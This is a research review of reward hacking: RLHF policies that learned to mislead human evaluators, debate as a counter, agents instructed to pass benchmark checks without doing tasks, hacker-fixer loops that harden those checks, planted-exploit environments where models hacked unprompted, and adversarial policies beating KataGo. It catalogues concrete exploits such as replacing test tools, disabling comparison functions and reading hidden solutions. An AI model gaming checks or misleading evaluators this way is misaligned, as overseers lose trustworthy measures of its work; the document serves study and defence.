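In the reading task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers paid more for correct verdicts.

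In the reading task, the reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. In the programming task, the reward was 1 if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. The gold score was based on the known answer in the reading task and on the full set of tests, 34 on average, in the programming task.

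| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate here is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators called correct, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. If it had not changed at all, nearly all the extra approval in the programming setting would have gone to wrong programs. On the same assumption, evaluators in the setting with the task-specific reward model would have approved more wrong answers and somewhat fewer right ones, since their error rate rose by much more than their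 approval did.

Reduced effort doesn't explain why evaluators got worse. They used the full three minutes on reading comprehension questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). The model's methods had changed. Before training, it often invented irrelevant evidence or argued for one answer and then the other. After training, the evidence it invented was relevant and its arguments were consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the three to five tests that evaluators wrote. One such program passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

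The programming reward was based on whether the code passed a few simple tests. Wen and colleagues chose it because evaluators also relied on similar tests, and it agreed with their verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.63). The policy never trained on the evaluators' verdicts, but what it learned from passing the tests also worked on evaluators, who checked code in much the same way. An outcome check that leaves much untested can therefore train a policy to mislead people in almost the same way a reward model can.

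When the researchers instead based the reward on the known answers or the full set of tests, correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less. Evaluators became more confident and better calibrated about programs, but in the reading task they were more often unsure, because the reward did not encourage good explanations. Kirchner and colleagues' baseline had the same weakness in a more extreme form. A policy rewarded only for the result has no incentive either to mislead its readers or to be readable.

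### The dispute over the set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll accept in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. But they argue that the original paper's training was so flawed that the policy could learn little except how to mislead on the reading task.

The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before passing them to the policy. GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward models received none of the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the policy learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time and argue for it.

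They then fixed one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward model. They gave both models the whole story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, while in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%.

The repair changed several things at once, so they also ran the new model with the text cut as before. Accuracy hardly rose above chance, which shows how much the missing text mattered. But reward hacking, which they define as true accuracy falling while the reward rises, did not return. This fits poorly with their claim that the missing text entirely explains the original reward hacking, because the newer model or the written reasoning must also have played a part. Their definition also excludes a policy whose accuracy stays at chance while its arguments become more persuasive, even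 though such a policy would mislead more and more readers.

In the programming task, the critics found that about 30% of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input limit. A tight output limit may also have encouraged the dense code that evaluators struggled to read. In a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

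Wen and colleagues reply in the same post that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source, and they still say the deception was unintended. The original paper didn't mention either choice.

The critics did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the repaired training would make wrong answers more convincing to people. The original measurements still show that the original policies misled the people who evaluated them. They are weaker evidence about ordinary training, at least for the reading task, because if a policy can't find the answer and gets no extra reward for finding it, it can raise its reward only by persuasion. Lyu and colleagues' policies likewise exploited their judges only on problems that the policies could rarely solve honestly.

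### One persuader or two

Wen and colleagues defend leaving out the passage partly by pointing to debate experiments, in which the judge also can't see the text. The best known of these, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), used hard questions about science-fiction stories, each with one right answer and one tempting wrong one. Only the persuaders could read the story.

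In the design called consultancy, a single model argues for an answer the researchers assign to it, and the judge may question the model. The answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's claims. Both designs last three rounds and allow the same total number of words.

| Judge | No help | One persuader | Two opposed persuaders |
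|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% correct | 78% | 88% |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then made the persuaders stronger, mainly through best-of-n sampling. Another language model chose the argument most likely to persuade the judge, without using the known answers. As a lone persuader became more convincing, the judge's accuracy fell, because the extra persuasiveness helped wrong answers more than right ones. In debates, stronger debaters gained more when they argued for the right answer, and accuracy rose.

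The same optimisation against a judge therefore did harm in consultancy and good in debate, and the human judges' mistakes suggest why. In consultancy, they most often went wrong because they failed to get the important quotations out of a persuader defending the wrong answer. In debate, the opponent had an incentive to supply those quotations, and judges most often went wrong because the debater with the right answer chose weak ones.

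The human judges had more preparation than most evaluators get. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 and kept 21, chosen for agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations. The judges then worked through several weeks of practice questions before the test. They were at least 75% confident in their debate verdicts on about two-thirds of questions, and those verdicts were right 94% of the time. Letting the judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

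These results depend on two favourable conditions. First, a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the story word for word. Without that check, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story, and the judge would have had no way to tell. Chandna and colleagues raise a related point against Wen and colleagues' defence, since judges in the debate experiments had aids that the reward models lacked. Second, the search was small, mostly a choice among at most 16 drafts of an argument. By Gao and colleagues' formula, that is a KL distance of about 1.8 from the original model, and reinforcement learning can move a model much further.

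### Debaters trained to win

At Google DeepMind, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) applied that stronger pressure in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. Reference answers play no part in training, and the judge does not see them. In the debate version, the model writes a solution as the solver, then critiques it as the critic. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the solution's final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share r of votes in its favour, and the critic's is 1 − r.

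They compared this with two simpler arrangements, one with a solver and a judge but no critic, and one in which a program checks the final answer against the known one.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell from its peak, and the judge's verdicts became less related to whether answers were right. With a critic, the verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more useful than the two-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training. But some of the stability may come from slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on solutions.

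The critic also attacked the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long text. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but also prevented some critiques that needed more space. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to fool the judge unless something restricts it.

Kenton and colleagues also discuss several other debate studies from 2026, which had mixed results. Wells and colleagues trained debaters in a similar way and found that solutions became more accurate while critics learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model in that study could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why Wells and colleagues weakened it by limiting the length of its reasoning. Gould and colleagues used best-of-n selection and found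 that adding a critic helped but optimising the critic added little. Elasky and colleagues found that debate without training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Training a lone persuader still seems to make it more dishonest. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained a sender to persuade a receiver, using cases from the Old Bailey, a London criminal court. The sender could only select from a fixed set of evidence, which made fabrications easier to identify. After 100 steps of GRPO, the sender used false information and misrepresentation much more often, especially if the receiver was hard to persuade. A more sceptical receiver may therefore make honest arguments less rewarding without making dishonest ones rarer. Another language model counted the dishonest tactics, so the counts depend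 on its judgment.

### How known answers entered each design

Known answers had different roles in these studies, which affects how far their results apply to questions without such answers.

| Study | What rewarded the persuader | Role of known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | The verifier's score and whether the answer fitted the role | Gold score, and training signal for prover and verifier |
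| Wen and colleagues | A reward model or two simple tests | Gold score, and reward in a comparison run |
| Khan and colleagues | Another model's estimate of what would persuade | Gold score |
| Kenton and colleagues | The judge's votes | Gold score, and reward in a comparison run |

In the prover-verifier game, known answers ensure that every solution counted as a successful attack has a wrong answer. Bukharin and colleagues had to infer this from disagreement between two reward models. The game also uses the known answers to train the verifier to reject convincing solutions that are wrong. This makes the experiment clean, but the method is hard to use where nobody knows the answers, as Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge. The debate methods don't need known answers for training, although their developers needed them to find out that debate worked.

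Checking against a known final answer also doesn't test the reasoning that led to it. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to decide only whether the final answer was right, so a faulty argument that happened to reach the right answer counted as a success. Kirchner and colleagues asked their contractors to judge the whole solution, which is closer to what a reader needs.

Some tasks have a correct answer that people could find but usually don't look for. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) makes this point about references. People can't tell whether an answer that looks sourced really is without checking the sources, and developers who collect people's preferences usually skip that step because it is expensive. A policy trained on those preferences can therefore earn reward by inventing a reference, even though anyone who looked it up could show that it was false.

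## Agents told to pass a program's checks without doing the task

Most of the rewards attacked so far were based on someone's judgment. Program checks can also be exploited, though this should be harder because good writing doesn't raise the score. Tests can leave out requirements, and an agent that works on a computer may be able to interfere with them. Researchers have measured how often such weaknesses exist by telling agents to pass the checks without doing the task.

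In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,968 tasks from five collections that developers use to test agents at the command line. Each task instructs an agent to do something such as repair a program or configure a server. The agent works in a container, an isolated software environment with its own files, and a test script then checks the result. In *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, one of the five collections, an agent passes only if every test succeeds.

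The attackers were Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. Each model received the tasks with an added instruction to look for a shortcut past the checks, but could not read the checking code. They found at least one exploit in each of 323 tasks, 16% of the total.

That percentage depends on a large number of attempts. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset of exploits that came out of the audit. A first sweep of more than 40,000 attempts, roughly 20 per task, produced 395 candidate tasks. Further attempts confirmed 331 of them, slightly more than the 323 that Zhong and colleagues count. The remaining tasks withstood about 20 attempts each by these models, but their checks may still be unsound.

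### Sorting exploits from honest solutions

An agent told to cheat may solve the task anyway, so a passing run is not necessarily an exploit. Zhong and colleagues had a language model read the 4,848 runs that passed the tests. It marked 3,632 (75%) as exploits, and the researchers discarded the rest.

*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, includes the instructions for this judge. The judge received the record of the run, the reward and the test output. A run counted as honest if the agent completed the task in a normal way, whatever it had been told to do, and as an exploit if the reward came from a weakness in the checks.

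Separating honest solutions from exploits made a large difference for one attacker, Claude Opus 4.6. It solved the task honestly in 1,027 of its 2,146 passing runs, so counting every pass as an exploit would have nearly doubled its exploit count. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved the task honestly in only 38 of its 1,533 passing runs.

To check the judge, Zhong and colleagues inspected the first 49 tasks in which it had found an exploit, and agreed with it on all 49. If these had been a random sample, the share of tasks flagged by mistake would probably be below 6%. They report no similar inspection of the 1,216 runs that the judge classified as honest, so the judge may have missed some exploits.

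The judge could also read the agents' written reasoning, which often revealed the exploit. Bercovich and colleagues measured how much this helps by having GPT-5.4 rate how suspicious each run looked. At a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs, GPT-5.4 caught 82% of exploits when it saw everything, 62% when another model had removed mentions of hacking from the reasoning, and 44% when it saw only actions and their results. The reward under attack in these studies is a program check, but the gold score is a judgment, which would be less reliable for agents that concealed what they were doing.

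### Two counts from the same audit

Zeng and colleagues report that the audit found 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, or 22%. In Terminal Bench 2.0 alone, they report 47 hackable tasks out of 89, compared with 13 in the earlier paper.

The total is smaller because of duplicates. Bercovich and colleagues note that 108 tasks appear in two of the collections, and subtracting them from 1,968 leaves 1,860. The larger number of hackable tasks is harder to explain, because both papers describe the same three attackers, 4,848 passing runs and 3,632 exploits. Both also find 238 hackable tasks in SETA, the largest collection, so the whole increase is in the other four, where the count rises from 85 to 171.

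Double counting can't account for that increase, since the original dataset contains only 107 hackable tasks outside SETA, even with duplicates. Counting all 395 candidates from the first sweep wouldn't be enough either. Zeng and colleagues may have used a looser criterion or added runs without updating the totals, but they don't explain the difference.

A rate as high as 47 of 89 is still plausible. Zhong and colleagues later worked with 77 Terminal Bench tasks, and their audit had already found exploits in 28. Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, given three new attempts per task, found exploits in about 36. Combining the attempts from three such experiments raised the count to about 51. Any count of hackable tasks is a lower limit that rises with the number of attempts.

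### Incomplete checks and alterable checks

A program check can fail in two ways. It may measure real results but not cover everything the task requires, which better tests can fix. It may also let the agent change the code, tools, files or measurements that determine the reward, in which case it needs a barrier between the agent and the scoring.

In one task, the agent had to write a program that diagnosed failing disks from their technical data. The check was incomplete, so the attacker's program could ignore the data and use the names of the test files, which happened to describe the disks' condition. In another task, the agent had to set up a virtual display with three resolutions, and attackers found three ways to pass. The check was alterable, and one exploit replaced the tool that the tests used to inspect the display. Protecting that tool would have left the other two exploits working.

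Bercovich and colleagues sorted the 3,632 exploits into eleven overlapping classes. The nine largest suggest how common each weakness is.

| Class of exploit | Runs | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A program that passes the tests but does no real work | 2,243 | Incomplete check |
| Invented output | 1,071 | Incomplete check |
| A result that fits the wording of the task but not its purpose | 849 | Incomplete check |
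| Reading the tests or the answers | 529 | Leaked information |
| Replacing system tools or libraries | 428 | Alterable check |
| A trivially simple method that happens to pass | 339 | Incomplete check |
| Changing data that the agent and the tests share | 322 | Alterable check |
| Unused code that contains the expected keywords | 312 | Incomplete check |
| Manipulating timers, counters or scores | 236 | Alterable check |

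Attackers who couldn't see the checking code mostly got past it by doing less than the task required. The counts for the three classes of attack that alter the check add up to 986, so these attacks cover at most 27% of the runs.

### The hacker-fixer loop

Zhong and colleagues then tried to repair the checks automatically. Their method, the hacker-fixer loop, resembles the adversarial training of reward models, but it also tests whether honest work still passes. It uses three agents, called the hacker, the fixer and the solver:

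1. The solver attempts the original task up to four times. The researchers drop any task that it can't solve.
2. The hacker tries to pass the checks without doing the task. It has three attempts per round, and on the later ones it can read summaries of its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
3. The fixer studies a successful exploit and edits a copy of the checks to block it. If it thinks the hacker solved the task honestly, it can leave the checks alone.
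4. The solver attempts the task under the edited checks. If it passes, the edit becomes permanent. If it fails, the loop discards the edit and gives the fixer a record of the failure.
5. The hacker attacks the new version, for up to ten rounds.

Without the fourth step, the fixer could stop every exploit by rejecting everything.

Two additions widen the search. The first lets the hacker read the checking code, although the attackers who later test the result can't. This helped on KernelBench, a set of tasks in which an agent writes a fast program for a graphics processor. The reward is the running time of a reference program divided by the running time of the agent's program. A hacker who had read the code noticed that slowing the reference program would also raise this ratio. Hackers with access to the code exploited this twice, while none of 49 attempts without access did.

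The second addition is a shared store of patches. Fixers add general repairs to it, such as protection for the timer, and fixers on other tasks can adopt them. On KernelBench, the final check for the first task combined repairs from 13 other tasks and none from the first task itself.

### One shared check and many separate ones

Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the results with the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of its attacks followed descriptions of published exploits, and others were unaided.

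| Gemini 3.1 Pro's attempts that passed | Original checks | Hardened checks |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, published exploits | 62% | 0% |
| KernelBench, unaided attacks | 76% | 0% |
| KernelBench, honest solutions | 98% | 98% |
| Terminal Bench, published exploits | 50% | 39% |
| Terminal Bench, unaided attacks | 39% | 17% |
| Terminal Bench, honest solutions | 76% | 65% |

On KernelBench, an attack counted as successful if the check reported at least a twelvefold speedup. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.7's unaided attacks also fell from 61% to zero.

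The 0% result on KernelBench is narrower than it sounds. The researchers measured it on one task, multiplying square matrices, because all 100 tasks in that part of the benchmark use the same check. They also generated the attacks once and rescored the same submissions under each version of the check. That is reasonable for attackers who get no feedback, but each reward gives a policy in training some information about what the check accepts.

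The loop's final version was also unusable, because it rejected every honest solution. To save time, the researchers had replaced the solver with one fixed reference solution. That solution didn't use the standard method for submitting custom code, so nothing warned the fixers when they blocked that method. A fixer on one task noticed the problem and corrected it in round 11, but the task then imported the faulty patch again from the shared store. The 98% in the table comes from a further repair after the loop, in which a fixer saw an honest solution that the check had rejected.

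KernelBench was easier to harden because one program checked every task, so attacks and repairs from a hundred tasks all improved the same check. It was also fairly clear what the program had to establish, namely whether the outputs matched the reference and how long they took. Access to the code alone cut the success rate of published exploits to 2%, and the shared store alone cut it to 6%. With neither, the exploits still succeeded 52% of the time.

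The 77 Terminal Bench tasks share some standard scripts, but each has its own tests. Repairing the shared scripts can protect every task from a general attack, but a requirement missing from one task's tests has to be found and fixed in that task. Some requirements can't be checked from inside the container. For example, securely overwriting a file leaves the same visible result as only deleting it, so no test run there can show which the agent did.

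Tighter tests also rejected some honest solutions. On a task about debugging a statistical model, the fixer added a comparison with one reference calculation. This stopped attackers that faked the signs of success, but also rejected solutions from honest agents that had changed the calculation in a reasonable way.

The eight published exploits on Terminal Bench were all proposed by people, and all interfered with the tools or scripts that the tests relied on. After hardening, 92% of the tasks were still vulnerable to at least one of them. Hardening without access to the checking code even raised the exploits' success rate from 52% to 56%, or from 43% to 51% when a judge removed honest solutions. Zhong and colleagues think this happened because a hacker without access never tried this kind of attack, while the fixers' new scripts gave such attacks more to interfere with.

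### Isolating the check from the agent

Zeng and colleagues changed the order of the work by first moving the checks out of the agent's reach, then running the loop on whatever weaknesses remained. They aimed for weak-to-strong hardening, in which a current, weaker model prepares checks for stronger future agents.

The isolation is mostly automatic. A program runs the reference solution in a temporary container and records which files the solution changes. It uses this record to list the outputs to copy into a fresh container, where the tests run. The agent can then affect the tests only through the files on the list. During the loop, the fixer can edit both the list and the tests.

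The researchers also made it harder for a patch to reject honest solutions. A reviewing model blocks changes that weaken the checks or alter the task, stored honest solutions must still pass, and a solver must complete the task from the original instruction alone.

The loop ran for up to 15 rounds. The weaker model was GPT-5.6-Luna on Terminal Bench and SETA, and GPT-5.6-Terra on KernelBench. Three stronger models attacked the results. The table shows the success rates of Claude Opus 5, usually the most effective of the three.

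| Tasks and state of the check | Honest solutions | Unaided attacks | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the checking code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench, original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Terminal Bench, isolated | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Terminal Bench, isolated and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench, original | 98.7% | 93.1% | 67.9% | 98.1% |
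| KernelBench, isolated | 100.0% | 3.1% | 3.8% | 92.5% |
| KernelBench, isolated and repaired | 98.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 81.1% |

Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, decided which successful attacks were real exploits. The 102 Terminal Bench tasks were ones that Luna could both solve and hack, so the rates for the original checks are higher than they would be for randomly selected tasks.

The known exploits for Terminal Bench were the same eight as before. They work by altering the check, and isolation alone stopped most of them. Isolation did almost nothing against attackers who could read the checking code. These attackers could look for requirements that the tests missed, or for a way to send harmful files through the list of outputs. Later repairs reduced their success by a third.

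Repairing the checks was not enough without isolating them. When Zeng and colleagues ran the loop without isolation, attacks with known exploits still succeeded 82.0% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the full method. The tests a fixer adds don't help much if the agent can replace the program that runs them.

This experiment comes close to directly testing whether outcome-grounded rewards lose their advantage when an optimiser can act on the scorer. It varied the agent's ability to reach the scorer while keeping the tasks, attackers and number of attempts the same. As predicted, unaided attacks succeeded much less often once the checks were isolated from the agent. Claude Opus 5's success rate on Terminal Bench fell by more than half. The drop was smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 23.2% to 19.9%. The experiment didn't include a judgment-based reward, so it can't show whether the isolated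 checks were better than a judge.

Isolation is also incomplete when the tests have to run the agent's program. One Terminal Bench task asks for a repair to Astropy, a software library for astronomers. After isolation, the attacker could still replace the real tests with its own, because the list of outputs included the whole working folder. The fixer narrowed the list to the file that needed repair. The attacker's code then disabled a comparison function while the tests were running, and when the fixer replaced that function, the code disabled the replacement too. Later, the attacker made up answers for the particular cases in the tests, or ended the tests early. Each fix exposed another weakness, alternating between checks that the submitted code could alter and checks that covered too little.

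Claude Opus 5 failed in all three attempts on that task, even with access to the checking code. It had succeeded in all three against a version that the fixer repaired only once, after studying a collection of attacks. Across the 102 tasks, attackers with access succeeded 83.3% of the time after one round of repair with the same safeguards, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. But the loop also cost about six times as much, so the extra computation may explain part of the difference. It was still cheap, at roughly $1.45 per task.

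### What the weaker model's advantage was

Zeng and colleagues' results show the limits of the earlier success on KernelBench. In both papers, the hardened checks stopped nearly every attack by agents that couldn't read them. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 5 exploited 88.7% of the 53 hardened KernelBench tasks at least once when it could read the check. On one of them, the loop had ended after three failed attacks by the weaker hacker, but Claude Opus 5 then passed by doing the calculation on a processor that the timer didn't monitor.

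Much of the protection against stronger agents therefore came from the weaker hacker's access to the checking code. When Zeng and colleagues removed that access on Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5's unaided attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time instead of 12.1%. Stronger agents given the same access succeeded in 40% to 63% of attempts, even against the fully hardened checks. A weak model that can read a check can harden it fairly well against a strong model that can't, but this doesn't amount to general protection from stronger models.

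SETA was harder to protect, though the same method helped. The success rate of Claude Opus 5's attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1% when it worked unaided, and from 98.9% to 74.2% when it had the checking code. The pass rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest solutions also fell, from 92.5% to 84.5%. SETA's makers built its tasks automatically as training environments, so weaknesses in them could affect what a policy learns. But neither team trained a policy on hardened checks, and Zeng and colleagues leave that for future work.

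### Exploits planted in advance

A red-team attack shows only what an agent can do when told to cheat, and someone still has to judge which successes were exploits. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoided both limitations by planting the exploits themselves and not telling the agents to cheat. They gave agents text games and a simulated file system, and software recorded whether an agent used a planted exploit.

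Agents could use four kinds of exploit. In single-player games, an agent could open a hidden file with the solution or use a flaw in the game's code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. Twelve models played 21 games in all, with five runs of three consecutive games for each. The hack rate is the share of runs in which the agent used an exploit at least once.

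On average, the models used the flaw in the code in 34.8% of runs, read the opponent's instructions in 17.5%, used the hidden solution in 12.7% and inserted text in 3.8%. GPT-5.4 had the lowest overall rate of exploit use, at 8.5%, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, at 28.5%. How often a model used one exploit was a poor predictor of how often it used another. Gemini 3.1 Pro used the flaw in the code in 8% of runs and read its opponent's instructions in 34.3%, while GPT-5.4 used the flaw in 28% and read the instructions in 2.9%.

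Roth and colleagues also varied the conditions for five of the models. Harder games usually led to more exploits, which fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that policies in training exploited judges only on hard problems. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Telling a model that it would be replaced if it lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini hacked less under more pressure. When models played ten word games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, some took several games to discover the hidden solution, then used it in almost every later game.

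Automatic detection shows whether an agent took a particular action, but not whether the action was cheating. The software counted any reading of the hidden solution as a hack, even though an agent might open the file while looking around, and the basic instructions gave only the rules of the game. The rates also depend on how easy the researchers made the exploits to find. They are much more useful for comparing models under the same conditions than for estimating how often agents cheat elsewhere.

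*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) applies the same design to the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.1, with hidden solutions and readable tests as the planted exploits. Version 2.1 revised 28 tasks after user reviews, which should leave fewer accidental weaknesses. The detector would miss any that remain, so an agent that exploited one would appear honest.

### How often tests accept wrong work

Developers who reward an agent for passing tests also need to know how often the tests accept bad work from an agent that is trying to do the task. The attack success rates don't measure this, because the attackers were looking for gaps in the tests.

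Zhong and colleagues provide a little evidence that the original Terminal Bench tests are accurate when agents attempt the tasks normally. A judge examined those agents' passing runs and flagged five as improper. The researchers read the five and considered one a mistake by the judge and four borderline. Removing all five lowered the pass rate only from 76.1% to 75.2%. The judge was mainly looking for shortcuts, though, and might have overlooked bugs that the tests missed in sincere solutions. The same tests accepted 39% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided attacks, so their accuracy on ordinary work is as poor a guide to their resistance to attack as it was for judges.

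These audits don't measure what share of accepted software patches (changes to an existing program) are wrong. The nearest comparison is the expanded set of HumanEval tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, but HumanEval consists of short programs written from scratch. A patch can fix the reported fault and break something elsewhere in a large program, so the error rate among accepted patches may well be different.

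## Adversarial opponents for game players trained on wins and losses

Unlike a test suite, which can leave out part of a task, the rules of a game fully determine who wins. If a designer wants a program that wins, the game's result is the true objective rather than a proxy. Even so, researchers have made very strong game-playing programs lose to very weak opponents. They freeze the strong player, called the victim, and train a second agent, the adversary, only to beat it. Since the victim no longer changes, it becomes part of the adversary's environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can search for the victim's weaknesses.

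*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) introduced this design with simulated robots. The victims had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which an agent trains against versions of itself. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps. It could observe the victim's actions but not the victim's weights, and it received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw.

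In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A blocker trained by self-play beat the runner in 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86% without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

The runner might simply have been bad at dealing with strange opponents. But blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, so the adversary's success came from the search. (The same control was less clear in a penalty shoot-out, where such opponents won 30% to 50% of games against some victims.)

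Gleave and colleagues then hid the adversary from the runner by replacing the adversary's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position. The runner now won 99% of games against the same adversary. Against the ordinary blocker, hiding the opponent raised the runner's losses from 47% to 78%. The adversary had therefore been winning through what the runner saw, not by physically blocking it.

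The attack was weaker in other games. In sumo wrestling, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. It beat one victim 88% of the time this way, but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. The attack was also much less effective when the wrestlers were four-legged robots with fewer joints, perhaps because the adversary controlled less of what the victim saw.

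### Two attacks on KataGo

The robots were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have disappeared with better training. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves, and a part of it called the value head estimates the probability of winning from any position. The value head learns from the results of self-play games. Before each move, KataGo can search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, and Wang and colleagues estimate that with more than 128 visits per move, KataGo is stronger than any human player.

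The attackers had grey-box access, which means they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. The adversary used the network to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. It started from random weights and played against stronger and stronger versions of KataGo, learning only from its own side of each game.

The first attack made KataGo pass too early. In Go, the game ends when both players pass consecutively. The adversary secured one corner and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and a computer scored the board under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which gave KataGo no points for territory that still contained the adversary's stones.

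People usually score differently, agreeing on which stones are dead and removing them before counting, so a human player might have passed in the same position and expected to win. Wang and colleagues report that some people suspected KataGo had lost only because it was following human conventions. They reply that KataGo had trained under a range of rules, including those used in the match, and that they had switched off its optional features for human-style play. KataGo's developer estimated that the match rules made up a few per cent of the training data, or 10% to 20% ignoring small differences, such as whether players may capture their own stones.

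The match was fair, but the attack stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits per move, and a hard-coded rule against early passing defeated it in all 1,000 test games. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against KataGo with that rule in place. This adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then captures the ring of KataGo stones around them. Losing so many stones also loses the game under human scoring, so the objection to the first attack doesn't apply.

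| | Passing attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, as a share of KataGo's | 0.13% | 14% |
| Wins against KataGo without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Wins at 4,096 visits per move | Fails from 32 visits | 97.3% |
| Wins at 10 million visits per move | – | 72% of 50 games |

Neither adversary plays Go well. A novice on the team beat both. The cyclic adversary also played more than 2,300 public games on a Go server and ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in these games because it predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo. Still, the losses show that it had found a specific weakness in KataGo rather than a better way to play.

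People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 games out of 15. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional win almost every time. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that normally beat the best human players.

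### Where KataGo's evaluation failed

KataGo won only 1.2% of 250 games against the passing adversary, although its value head put its chance of winning above 99.5% after its last move. The adversary's network, which had trained on such games, estimated the adversary's win rate at 98.6%, close to the actual 98.8%. A neural network can therefore evaluate these positions well, and Wang and colleagues think KataGo failed because the positions were so unlike those in its self-play games. During the cyclic attack, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

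More search corrected some of these errors. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each from which KataGo could have won. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But the final adversary had trained against KataGo using more search, and it set deeper traps. In five positions from that adversary's games, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

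### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions taken from the cyclic attack. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the defended program at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo and tried two more defences.

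| Defence | Visits per move | Adversary's wins | Adversary's compute, as a share of the victim's |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year of training on attack positions | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| The same, with newer attacks added | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
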